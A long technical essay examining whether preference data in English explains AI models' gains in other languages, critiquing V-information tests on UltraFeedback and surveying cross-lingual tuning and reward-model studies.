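Which tests should pass depends on what the dataset is for. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits of usable information in the full text and 0.563 bits in a list of offensive words alone, so a model can learn to predict most of the labelling from swear words. The makers of such a dataset would want swear words to help, but they would also want the insufficiency test to pass, because a lot of hate speech contains no swearing. The test did pass at the usual threshold of 0.01 bits, but it would have failed at 0.1.

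### The test on UltraFeedback

Zhang and colleagues applied the non-exclusivity test to UltraFeedback. They used pycld2, a language identification package, to find the non-English words in each example and removed everything else. An English question with one French phrase in an answer would be reduced to that phrase. They then trained T5-base to predict preferences from the remaining words and compared its loss on held-out examples with that of a model given no text.

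The non-English words contained 0.0003 bits of usable information for T5-base, about 1% of the 0.0247 bits in the full text. The viability test passed because 0.0247 is above the threshold, but the non-exclusivity test failed. Under the calibrated model above, T5-base could pick the better answer about 59% of the time from the full text and 51% of the time from the non-English words alone.

Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of task in their work on preference data, and they do not specify which one T5-base performed when they report the UltraFeedback result. In preference modelling, the model sees both answers and predicts the preference label. In what they call direct alignment, the model sees the prompt and has to generate the preferred answer, and they average the surprise over all the tokens (words and word fragments) of that answer. They later explain the UltraFeedback result as showing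 that non-English terms do not help "to determine which response is more preferred", which suggests that T5-base was predicting the label. If so, the result does not cover what a model might learn about writing Korean from training on Korean answers.

An estimate of 0.0003 bits is too small to distinguish from zero. Another experiment with UltraFeedback gives a sense of the estimation error. GPT-4's scores determine the labels, so the text should add no information once a model knows the difference between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated this added information, the conditional V-information, with a larger relative of T5 and got 0.0026 bits, almost nine times the estimate for non-English words.

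Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an estimate can be from the true value. If the logarithm of every probability the models give lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\mathfrak{R} + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\mathfrak{R}$ is larger for more flexible families. Take 61,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$, and models that never give a label less than a 25% chance, so that $B$ is 2 bits. The last term alone is then about 0.04 bits, which is more than all the usable information in UltraFeedback. This is a worst case, and the actual error is probably much smaller. Zhang and colleagues also argue that they do not need the guarantee, because they are judging this particular dataset rather than the wider population that it came from. But the theory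 does not guarantee estimates this small.

### From the test to the positive externality

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "English monolingualism is a largely exclusive attribute" of the useful information, and that this suggests the improvement in other languages is a positive externality of training on English. They do not give the intermediate steps, but one can reconstruct a good argument.

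Preference tuning teaches a model through the difference between better and worse answers. If the non-English words don't help distinguish the two, a model can't learn preferences from them. Aligned models still improve in other languages, so in that case they must have learned preferences from the English words and carried them over. For example, a model may learn from English comparisons that a direct answer is better than a rambling one, which is just as true in German.

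By this argument, UltraFeedback's preferences could still be about English in practice even if a third of the dataset contained foreign words. Zhang and colleagues call it a de facto monolingual dataset for this reason.

By itself, the test can only provide evidence against the non-English words being a source of the gain. It does not show whether the gain comes from English training or from pretraining. The last step of the argument, from English preferences to better German answers, is an inference.

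### Response length, a feature that does carry information

A null result is more convincing if the same method detects an effect elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues ran a full set of tests, also with T5-base, on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments. In SHP, one comment counts as better than another if it has more upvotes and was posted no later. They tested the difference in length between the two comments.

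Length alone gave T5-base 0.066 bits, more than half of the 0.117 bits in the full text. To remove the length difference, the researchers repeated the shorter comment until it was as long as the other one. The text still contained 0.031 bits, so it held useful information besides length. When the model already had the length difference, adding the full text contributed another 0.069 bits.

| Input to T5-base | Usable information (bits) | Accuracy of an equally informed calibrated model |
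|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, non-English words only | 0.0003 | 51.0% |
| Threshold for passing or failing | 0.01 | 55.9% |
| UltraFeedback, full text | 0.0247 | 59.2% |
| SHP, lengths made equal | 0.031 | 60.3% |
| SHP, length difference only | 0.066 | 65.0% |
| SHP, full text | 0.117 | 69.9% |

The accuracies are conversions with the formula above, assuming evenly split labels, and not results that Zhang and colleagues report.

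The non-exclusivity test gives the clearest comparison between the two datasets. SHP keeps about a quarter of its usable information without the length difference, while UltraFeedback keeps about 1% without its English words. T5-base can evidently find a useful feature in preference data when there is one, at least if it is as simple as length.

The SHP figures also show that the estimates are rough. The text with equal lengths gave 0.031 bits, and adding the original text raised this by 0.073 to 0.104. The original text alone gave 0.117. A model with more input should never do worse, because it can ignore the extra input, so the estimates must have a combined error of at least 0.013 bits. That is more than the threshold and about half of the usable information in UltraFeedback.

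Zhang and colleagues expected the rarity of the words in a comment to affect the votes, but over all of SHP this feature provided only 0.006 bits of information and failed the test. It passed in a few forums that call for specialist knowledge, such as one for science questions, so a feature that fails on a whole dataset can still matter in part of it.

### Filtering the pairs and training again

If T5-base cannot use the non-English words, a developer should be able to remove some of the examples that contain them without making the trained model much worse. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, an open model much larger than T5-base. They removed the examples with the lowest PVI on the non-exclusivity test, which cut UltraFeedback from 61,000 pairs to 52,000, and trained the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

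They measured two kinds of accuracy on unfiltered held-out pairs. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy is the share in which the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is higher in the trained model than in the starting model.

Reward accuracy and preference accuracy can differ on the same pair. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected answer −90, perhaps because the rejected answer is shorter. After training, the values are −98 and −92. The preferred answer has gained probability relative to the rejected one, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the rejected answer is still more probable, so the pair counts as wrong for preference accuracy. This helps explain why the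 reward accuracies below are so much higher than the preference accuracies.

| Training pairs from UltraFeedback | Number of pairs | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| Without those of negative PVI for the full text | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |
| Without those of lowest PVI for the non-English words | 52,000 | 70.70% | 55.35% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that they kept accuracy "roughly the same" with 15% less data. This is fair for preference accuracy, which rose by 0.3 points. Reward accuracy fell by 1.65 points, slightly more than when they removed three times as many pairs based on the full text. They do not report repeated runs or the number of test pairs. With 2,000 test pairs, for instance, each reward accuracy would have a standard error of about one point, so the fall could be chance. They also did not test removing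 9,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback, so we cannot tell whether the fall is related to language.

The filtered set also still contained non-English words, because filtering removed only the examples whose non-English words were least useful to T5-base. Both accuracies concern preferences in UltraFeedback itself, so they would hardly show whether a model had become worse at answering in Korean.

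The experiment gives some support to using a small model to judge data for a larger one. On the harmlessness comparisons, Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs for which T5-base had a negative PVI on the full text, about 8,000 of 43,000. Mistral-7B's preference accuracy rose from 60.42% to 64.63%, while removing the same number at random left it at 60.72%. So the pairs removed using T5-base were also bad for Mistral-7B. On UltraFeedback, the same filter removed almost half of the pairs but made little difference to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's preferences are inherently hard to learn.

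Filtering on length had a much more visible effect. Zhang and colleagues dropped every SHP pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. Mistral-7B's preference accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, but its average answer shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6. They found this change only by measuring the model's own answers, and they report no such measurement, in any language, for the model trained without the 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

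## What the test result can and cannot show

Zhang and colleagues base a large claim about why models improve in other languages on a small number, 0.0003 bits. That number is an average over all of UltraFeedback's pairs, many of which contain no non-English words.

Removing the English words from an English-only pair leaves an empty text, which adds about zero bits to the average. If a share $s$ of the pairs contain non-English words, and those words carry $b$ bits per pair, the average for the whole dataset is about $s \times b$. The table shows what the result would be at different shares if the non-English words were as informative as the average full text, at 0.0247 bits. It also shows how many bits per pair they would need to carry to produce the published 0.0003 bits. Zhang and colleagues report only the 0.0247 and 0.0003 estimates, and the other results are calculated from them.

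| Share of pairs with non-English words | Test result if those words carried 0.0247 bits per pair | Bits per pair that would produce the published 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.0003 | 0.0247 |
| 5% | 0.0012 | 0.0060 |
| 15% | 0.0037 | 0.0020 |
| 30% | 0.0074 | 0.0010 |
| 41% | 0.0101 | 0.0007 |

About 40% of the pairs would have to contain non-English text for the test to pass at the 0.01 threshold. The highest estimate so far was 30%, so the test would probably have failed even if the non-English words were as useful as everything else. We therefore can't judge their value from the failure alone.

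We can interpret the size of the figure only if we know what share of the pairs contain non-English words. If all 9,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues filtered out do, the share is at least 15%, and it may be the 30% estimated earlier. The non-English words would then carry only 4% to 8% as much information per pair as the average full text. But some of those pairs may contain nothing more than a foreign name, and the estimate for prompts written in another language was only about 5%. If all the information came from that 5%, each pair would carry about a quarter as much as the average.

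T5-base probably learned less from the non-English words than from a typical full example, but how much less is unclear. The comparison is also uneven, because a full example has a prompt and two complete answers, while its non-English part may be one phrase. A fairer control would keep only as many English words from each pair as it has non-English words.

### Words that only help in context

Deleting the English can also remove context a model needs to make sense of the other language. Suppose a prompt asks in English for a Spanish translation of "The cat is asleep", and the two answers are "El gato duerme" and "El perro duerme" ("The dog is asleep"). The first answer is clearly better, but without the English request both are good Spanish sentences and there is no basis for choosing between them.

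The English words alone don't help here either, because they include the request but neither answer. The useful information exists only in the combination of English and Spanish, but the non-exclusivity test would record zero for the Spanish words and attribute everything to English.

Zhang and colleagues write that an exclusive attribute must also be sufficient, but this example shows that it need not be. Their insufficiency test would detect this, because it measures what the full text adds to the English words, but they do not report it for language in UltraFeedback. The dataset may contain many pairs like this because of FLAN's translation exercises.

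### Languages that T5 cannot read

T5 was a poor choice for judging text in languages other than English. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues pretrained it on web pages that software judged to be English with at least 99% probability (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). They built its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from ten parts English text and one part each of German, French and Romanian, because they planned to test it on translation into those languages. They note that T5 can therefore only process a "predetermined, fixed set of languages".

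T5's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, replaces characters outside this vocabulary with a marker for unknown text. Two different Korean answers can then become almost identical rows of unknown markers, separated by spaces and punctuation. The model has little basis for choosing between them, so it gives both labels about the same probability and the PVI is close to zero. This would happen even if the better answer were obvious to any Korean reader.

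*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) measured how often T5's tokenizer does this on Wikipedia text. To test how much grammar the model had learned in each language, Blevins and Zettlemoyer also froze T5's encoder, the part that reads the input, and trained a simple classifier on its output to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The table compares T5 with mBERT, a multilingual model, and with a baseline that uses each word's most common label.

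| Language | Unknown tokens in T5 | T5 accuracy | mBERT accuracy | Most common label per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.3% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| French | 0.3% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 89.6% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Japanese | 22.2% | 39.4% | 92.4% | 85.6% |
| Korean | 38.6% | 47.3% | 76.4% | 67.7% |
| Arabic | 41.3% | 43.2% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Hindi | 42.8% | 38.2% | 94.1% | 89.4% |

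In the last four languages, T5 does far worse than the baseline, which needs only to recognise each word. The share of unknown tokens understates how much of the text is lost. T5 uses an average of 2.32 tokens per Korean word, and about 0.9 of these are unknown. Most of the others are probably spaces and punctuation, so little of the word itself remains.

*Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too* (2024) reports the same weakness in models with English-only vocabularies. In Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi scientific abstracts, more than 60% of the tokens were unknown to such a model, which then has to rely on the remaining tokens, often numbers and names. With a multilingual model's tokenizer, the share of unknown tokens was at most 3% in every language.

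A larger model from the same family would not solve this. The Hugging Face user michaelroyzen complained in *Flan-T5 tokenizer supports neither Chinese nor many code-related tokens* that a later version of T5 could not handle Chinese, although its description listed the language. A reply on behalf of the developers explained that the model still used T5's "English-only" tokenizer and recommended a more suitable model for multilingual work.

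However, unreadable scripts cannot explain the whole result. Korean, Japanese and Russian make up about 36% of the messages in Tülu 2's nine most common non-English languages. If UltraFeedback has a similar mix, most of its non-English text is in the Latin alphabet, which T5 can represent. Even in Korean, T5 could detect which answer is longer, and length often helps predict which answer people prefer.

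But T5 has also seen very little of the non-English languages it can represent. Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimate that 0.22% of its pretraining text was not in English, with no single other language above 0.05%. A model trained on so little French may recognise a French noun but be unable to judge whether a French explanation is honest. T5 extracted only 0.0247 bits even from the full examples, most of which were in English, its best language.

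### How precise the estimate is

Some of Zhang and colleagues' other estimates are negative, although true V-information cannot be. When they tested whether rare words predict votes in individual Reddit forums, they got values between −0.0861 and 0.0286 bits. If they trained a separate model for each forum, the lowest estimate is off by more than eight times their threshold.

They may instead have trained one model on all the forums and averaged its PVI within each. In that case the negative values could be real. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the average PVI of part of a dataset is not its V-information, because the model has learned from the whole dataset, and patterns that improve its predictions overall can make them worse in one part.

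The same thing could happen between languages. Suppose the non-English words are worth 0.020 bits in 5% of UltraFeedback's pairs, perhaps those in Spanish and French, and −0.014 bits in another 5%, perhaps those in Korean and Japanese. The average over the dataset is then 0.0003 bits, the published figure, even though some of the text was nearly as useful as the average example.

Chance also matters, because the estimate depends on which pairs the researchers hold out for testing. For a calibrated model that extracts a small amount of information $I$, the standard error of the average over $N$ test pairs is about

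$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{N\ln 2}}$$

With 2,000 test pairs, for example, if 5% contained non-English text as useful as the average input, the true value would be 0.0012 bits with a standard error of 0.0013, so a result of 0.0003 would be ordinary. If 30% did, the true value would be 0.0074 bits with a standard error of 0.0033, and the same result would be surprising. The formula leaves out differences between training runs, which would make both standard errors larger.

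PVI values for single examples are even less reliable when there is so little usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared PVI values from different models on the same examples. The correlations were above 0.80 on a dataset with plenty of usable information, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a harder dataset with less. They expect the correlation to approach zero as the usable information does. The PVI scores that Zhang and colleagues used to choose which non-English pairs to remove may therefore be mostly noise. If so, their filter removed close to a random half of those pairs.

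### Predicting a label and answering in Korean

Even a precise estimate from a model that reads Korean would only measure how well that model predicts GPT-4's preferences. It may not show whether the trained assistant gives better answers in Korean, which is what a Korean user cares about, because a few examples can change a model's behaviour a lot while hardly affecting a dataset's average.

Shaham and colleagues improved instruction-following in other languages with only 40 multilingual examples. If UltraFeedback contained 40 Korean pairs and a model predicted every label with complete confidence, those pairs would contribute 40 bits in total, or 0.0007 bits per pair averaged over 61,000 pairs. This is more than twice the published figure but still far below the test's threshold, which would take 610 perfectly predictable pairs to reach.

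Shaham and colleagues used their examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a good Korean answer can help the model even if it isn't paired with a worse one. A test of preference labels cannot detect this benefit.

Ryan and colleagues' explanation is also about supervised fine-tuning data. A model like Tülu 2 could learn to answer in Korean at that stage, then learn from English comparisons to give more helpful answers in every language. In that case, both papers would be right, because they describe different stages of training.

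For preference tuning, Zhang and colleagues have good reason to look at predictability, since a model cannot learn a consistent preference from random labels. But labels that T5-base cannot predict may be predictable for a model that can process Korean.

The filtering experiment does not resolve this because its test pairs were mostly English. If 5% of the pairs were in other languages, a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy on that 5% would lower overall accuracy by only half a point.

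### What remains of the claim

Some of these objections apply less to what Zhang and colleagues wrote than to a stronger reading of it. They explicitly limit their judgements to the dataset they examined and write only that the result "suggests" a positive externality. They also say that users can adjust the threshold. Lowering it to 0.0001 would turn the failed test into a pass, but the estimate is too imprecise to justify a threshold that low.

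Besides the improvement on harmlessness data, another experiment gives some support to their use of a small model to judge data for a larger one. They divided UltraFeedback into five groups of about 12,000 pairs by how easily T5-base could predict the label from the full text, and trained Mistral-7B on each. The hardest group gave the lowest reward accuracy. The middle group and the one just above it gave the highest, and the easiest examples helped less. T5-base is evidently a reasonable guide to which pairs will help Mistral-7B when both models can read the text. This result doesn't justify trusting it on Korean pairs, where its input is mostly unknown tokens.

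The test result supports a narrower claim, that a reward model built on T5-base would learn nearly all its preferences from UltraFeedback's English words, or from those words in combination with others. A developer who uses such a model loses little by removing the non-English text. The result does not show that a multilingual model would learn as little from that text, or that English training caused the gains in other languages.

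### A better version of the test

The simplest improvement is to replace T5 with the multilingual version described in *mT5* (2020), which would suit the existing method well. An experimenter should first check that its tokenizer marks few tokens in UltraFeedback's non-English pairs as unknown, and that the model can predict preferences in a language where the labels are known to be good.

The test should then use only pairs whose prompt or answers are in another language, and keep their full text. This avoids the dilution and keeps any English that a translation exercise needs. The experimenter could also train one version of mT5 on the non-English pairs and another on an equal number of English pairs, then have both predict preferences in held-out non-English pairs. If the version trained on English did just as well, this would be direct evidence that preferences learned from English apply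 in other languages. If it did much worse, the non-English pairs must contain something that the English ones do not. Neither result would show how the models write, so the experimenter would still have to train an assistant and test its answers.

The results need confidence intervals computed from several training runs and from resampling the test pairs. UltraFeedback may be large enough for this. If 5% of it is in languages other than English, there are about 3,000 such pairs, and cross-validation can use each one once for testing. If the true value is 0.0247 bits, the estimate would then have a standard error of about 0.005, small enough to distinguish average usefulness from none. Separate results for each language would be much less precise.

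With so few pairs, a low estimate might only mean that the model had too little data to learn from. To check this, the experimenter can train on growing fractions of the data and see whether the estimate levels off, as Ethayarajh and colleagues describe. In one large dataset, they found that 80% of the training examples gave about the same result as all of them. They also found that training for too long lowers the estimate well before it reduces accuracy much, so the experimenter should stop training early.

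Translating the same pairs well into English would help explain a low result. If the translated pairs contain much more usable information, the preferences were already present in the original pairs, but the model could not read them well in that language. If the translations are equally uninformative, the labels themselves may be close to arbitrary, for example because all the answers were bad. The translator would have to preserve the mistakes in each answer, since a fluent translation of a clumsy Korean sentence could erase the flaw that made GPT-4 prefer the other answer. The comparison would also have to exclude translation exercises, which make no sense once both languages are English.

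## Evidence that English-only tuning improves other languages

Since 2022, several teams have tuned models on English data alone and then tested them in other languages. These experiments are more direct than the test on UltraFeedback because they measure how a tuned model behaves. Most found an improvement in those languages, but its size depends heavily on the training method and on what the model had learned before tuning.

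An English-only stage is a step of training in which every example is in English, whereas an English-only model would have seen only English in every step, including pretraining. No experiment in this section uses an English-only model. Suppose a developer takes an assistant that already answers requests in Korean and trains it further on English comparisons. If its Korean answers get better, that shows English comparisons can improve a Korean assistant, but they may still be unable to turn a base model into one.

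The experiments also share a weakness. None of the teams describes, in the main text of its paper, checking its English training data for stray text in other languages. Most teams trust that a dataset is English because its makers present it as English.

### Supervised fine-tuning from a base model

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two families of multilingual base models, BLOOM and mT5, on P3, a collection of English datasets worded as English requests, much like FLAN. BLOOM was pretrained on 46 languages and mT5 on 101. The team then tested the models on kinds of task left out of the fine-tuning, such as choosing the right ending for a short story.

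The largest BLOOM model scored close to chance on these tasks before tuning. After training on P3, its score on sentence completion in other languages rose by more than half. The task is a choice between two endings, so chance is 50%, and the tuned model must have picked the right ending about three times in four.

This is a real gain from English-only tuning, with no earlier tuning to explain it. But the model had to do little in the other languages. The instructions were in English even when the story was not, and the researchers only checked which ending the model made more probable. BLOOM may have already been able to read the stories and learned from P3 only how to follow English instructions. Muennighoff and colleagues searched BLOOM's pretraining data for languages included by accident, but they do not describe a similar search of P3.

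Versions trained on xP3, which extends P3 to 46 languages, did even better than those trained on P3. It's unclear how much the other languages contributed, because xP3 also adds new kinds of task, including translation and programming. Training on xP3 also improved results in English, which the researchers attributed to the extra tasks.

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) set a harder test in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, requiring the model to answer in the other language. They started from the base version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023 whose pretraining data was only about 2% non-English. They tuned it on either Dolly, which has 15,000 requests with answers by crowdworkers, or LIMA, which has 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Native or fluent speakers scored the answers to 30 requests in English, French, Portuguese and Russian from 0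 to 2.

| Tuning data for Llama 2 13B | Helpfulness in English | Helpfulness in the other three | Right language in the other three | Factual accuracy in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, English only | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.46 |
| LIMA, English only | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Dolly plus machine translations into the other three | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.24 |

After tuning on Dolly, the model usually replied in the right language and gave fairly helpful answers, but it made more factual mistakes in other languages than in English. Tuning on LIMA worked much less well outside English. An equally small sample of Dolly gave similar results, so the problem was probably the number of examples and not their content. When the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was too high, the model overfit to English and mixed English into its other answers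 or switched to English altogether.

The last row of the table nearly isolates the effect of training on text in the test languages, since the base model and the requests are the same. The model trained with translations was more likely to reply in the right language, but its answers were less helpful, scoring 1.09 instead of 1.35. Ninety answers are too few to be sure of this difference. When GPT-3.5 scored answers to a larger set of 113 requests, the drop was smaller, from 1.72 to 1.57. The four languages also had equal shares of the mixture, so if training lasted equally long, the model was trained on only a quarter as much English. Still, these results give no evidence that training on machine-translated examples leads to more helpful answers than training on English ones.

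Chirkova and Nikoulina report no score for the untuned Llama 2, so their figures measure how good the tuned model is but not how much tuning improved it. Tuning very likely did improve it, because a base model tends to continue a request instead of answering it. The helpfulness scores also leave out answers in the wrong language, which makes the models tuned only on English look somewhat better than they would to a user.

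Stray non-English examples could matter in an experiment of this size. Shaham and colleagues needed only 40 multilingual examples to improve instruction-following, which is less than 0.3% of Dolly and too few to notice by skimming the data. The stray examples would have to be about as useful as the ones Shaham and colleagues added on purpose, which is unlikely, but a language check could have ruled this out with little effort.

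### Preference tuning after multilingual fine-tuning

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, studied preference tuning with Aya 23, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages, but no preference tuning. They trained one version on 50,000 English prompts and another on the same number split evenly among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese.

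The study compared two training methods. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, here written by other models. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers. Here it wrote two answers to each prompt, a reward model scored both, and the training made the higher-scoring answer more probable and the lower-scoring one less probable.

GPT-4 Turbo compared each version's answer with the original Aya 23's answer to the same request and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table shows the results in the languages that each version had not trained on.

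| Languages in preference tuning | Method | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% | 2.0 points |
| English | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% | 7.3 points |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% | 3.8 points |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% | 19.4 points |

A win rate of 46.3% sounds like a defeat, but it is an improvement because of the ties. The original model has no separate score, since it is the opponent. Against a copy of itself it would win as often as it lost, and with the same share of ties that would give a win rate of about 43%. (The published rates in this row differ by 7.0 points, not 7.3. The averages over all 23 languages suggest that the loss rate is slightly too high and that 7.3 is about right.)

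The 2.0-point gain from DPO on English is so small that it may be due to chance. The test had 200 requests in each of 22 languages, which gives a standard error of at least 1.4 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the requests are translations of the same 200. RLOO's 7.3-point gain is much harder to explain by chance.

In English, DPO on English data won by 18.5 points and RLOO by 9.0. Each figure could be off by ten points or more because the test used only 200 requests. Still, they suggest DPO mostly improved the model's English, while RLOO improved all the languages by similar amounts. Dang and colleagues think a model generalises better when it trains on answers it generated itself. If they are right, a developer who tunes on English with DPO should expect much less benefit in other languages than one who uses reinforcement learning.

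Training on five languages helped far more than training on English alone, even in languages that were in neither training set. The two rows for each method cover slightly different languages, because only 18 languages were left to test the five-language version on. That version also trained on 10,000 English prompts instead of 50,000. For RLOO, the dataset supplies only the prompts, so most of the improvement must come from training the model to answer prompts in more than one language.

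The English prompts came from ShareGPT, which was also the largest source of non-English text in Tülu 2, so a language check would have been especially useful. But Aya 23 had already learned to answer in all the test languages, so a few stray non-English prompts would probably have changed it less than they would have changed a base model. The result is good evidence that English preference tuning can improve a multilingual assistant, as Zhang and colleagues supposed, but it doesn't show whether the earlier multilingual fine-tuning was necessary.

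### Toxicity and the neurons behind it

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found a much larger effect using DPO. They trained six models to prefer a harmless continuation over a toxic one for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts per language designed to provoke toxic text. The table shows how often an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 short continuations as toxic.

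| Model | Before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team trained only a small set of added parameters, under 2% of the total, to save memory. All the models except Aya 23 were base models, so earlier multilingual tuning cannot explain the effect.

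To find out why English training works in Korean or Russian, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Part of each layer in such a model is a large set of neurons, whose combined output for an internal state $x$ is

$$\sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

The key vector $k_j$ determines which patterns in the text activate neuron $j$, and $\sigma$ turns the match into an activation strength. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_j$ to the model's internal state, which makes certain words more probable.

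They first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's internal states. They picked the 100 value vectors most similar to the direction the classifier had learned, and found that 36 of the corresponding neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several of these neurons promoted words in many languages at once. One raised the probability of "women" and its equivalents in Dutch, Swedish and Russian.

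The team then lowered the activity of these 36 neurons by hand, without any training. mGPT has 196,608 such neurons, but changing only these 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO training in English also made the 36 neurons less active on prompts in every language, and the model used these same neurons when it wrote toxic text in other languages.

This account is convincing for one behaviour in one small model, and it also predicts where transfer should be weak. For each language, the team measured how easily they could match a sentence to its English translation by comparing the model's internal states. Toxicity fell most in the languages where matching was easiest (a correlation of 0.73), and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining.

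However, toxicity may be an unusually easy case. A model can become less toxic by suppressing something it already does, while a more helpful answer in Korean may require knowledge or phrasing that the model can't learn from English comparisons. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer when English training taught models to refuse malicious requests. Training against toxicity also made mGPT's continuations less fluent, raising their average perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text) from 18.74 to 23.68. But in BLOOM, the only model they tested for this, scores on general knowledge and reasoning in four languages hardly changed.

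### Reward models that work in another language

The experiments so far trained the assistant only on English text. A developer can also train a reward model on English preferences, then use it to train the assistant in the target language. This avoids the expensive step of collecting preferences in that language.

Take the two-answer version of RLOO. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each update to the assistant's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

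$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

If the prompt $x$ is in German, the assistant writes both answers in German, and the reward model contributes only the difference between their scores. The assistant receives no preference labels in any language. It learns to write more like the German answer that scored higher.

The reward model therefore has to do much less than the assistant. It must read German well enough to detect the qualities it learned to reward in English, such as naming the two rivers instead of praising the landscape, but it doesn't have to write German. It can even be biased against German text, because an equal penalty on both answers cancels out when their scores are subtracted. The bias matters only if one of the answers is in English.

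In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model trained in one language can improve a model's answers in another, using summaries in six languages and conversations in three. They built each reward model on a multilingual base model and trained it on human ratings in a single language. They then used it in another language, either for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several answers. Self-described native or advanced speakers preferred the results to the same model's earlier answers in up to about 70% of cases.

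A rate of 50% would mean no effect. The judges saw 250 pairs for each combination of languages with reinforcement learning, so the 70% result, which is the top of the range, has a standard error of about 3 points. For summaries, the rate averaged 58.8% over all 30 combinations of two different languages when the system picked the best of several answers and a language model was the judge.

A reward model trained in a different language from the assistant's sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models learn accidental biases from their training data, such as scoring certain words higher. An assistant can learn to exploit these biases by using those words, but rarely when it writes in another language. Word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another,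 which weakly supports this explanation.

The assistants in these experiments had already gone through supervised fine-tuning in the target language. When the team replaced that data with machine translations for the summarization task, picking the best of several answers worked much less well, partly because the translated examples came from different kinds of text. Reinforcement learning got only slightly worse results, except in a few runs that broke down. So a reward model can transfer, but the assistant still needs to be able to produce reasonable answers.

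In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether English is a good language for training reward models. They gathered 86,000 comparisons from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on each language version, starting from two small multilingual assistants, and used a translated benchmark to test whether the reward models scored the better of two answers higher.

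| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in that language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in English | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in that language | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English models did best every time, but the comparison between languages is not fair because they trained on original text and the others on machine translations. The table may only show that good English data beats translated data. That is still useful to developers without native preference data, who have to choose between the two.

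Results also differ widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 26.7 points higher than the one trained on translated Chinese on reasoning questions, many of which involve code. On ordinary chat questions it scored 14 points lower, at 54.7%, barely above chance. Without the reasoning questions, the models trained on translated Chinese would have scored two or three points higher on average than the English-trained ones.

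Hong and colleagues explain the English advantage by how much each kind of training disturbs the original model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and measured how similar its internal states were across the languages. Training in English kept these states closest to the original model's, while training in Korean made them most alike across languages. They argue that this convergence destroys distinctions the model needs. Clumsy translations in the training data might also cause the damage, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two causes.

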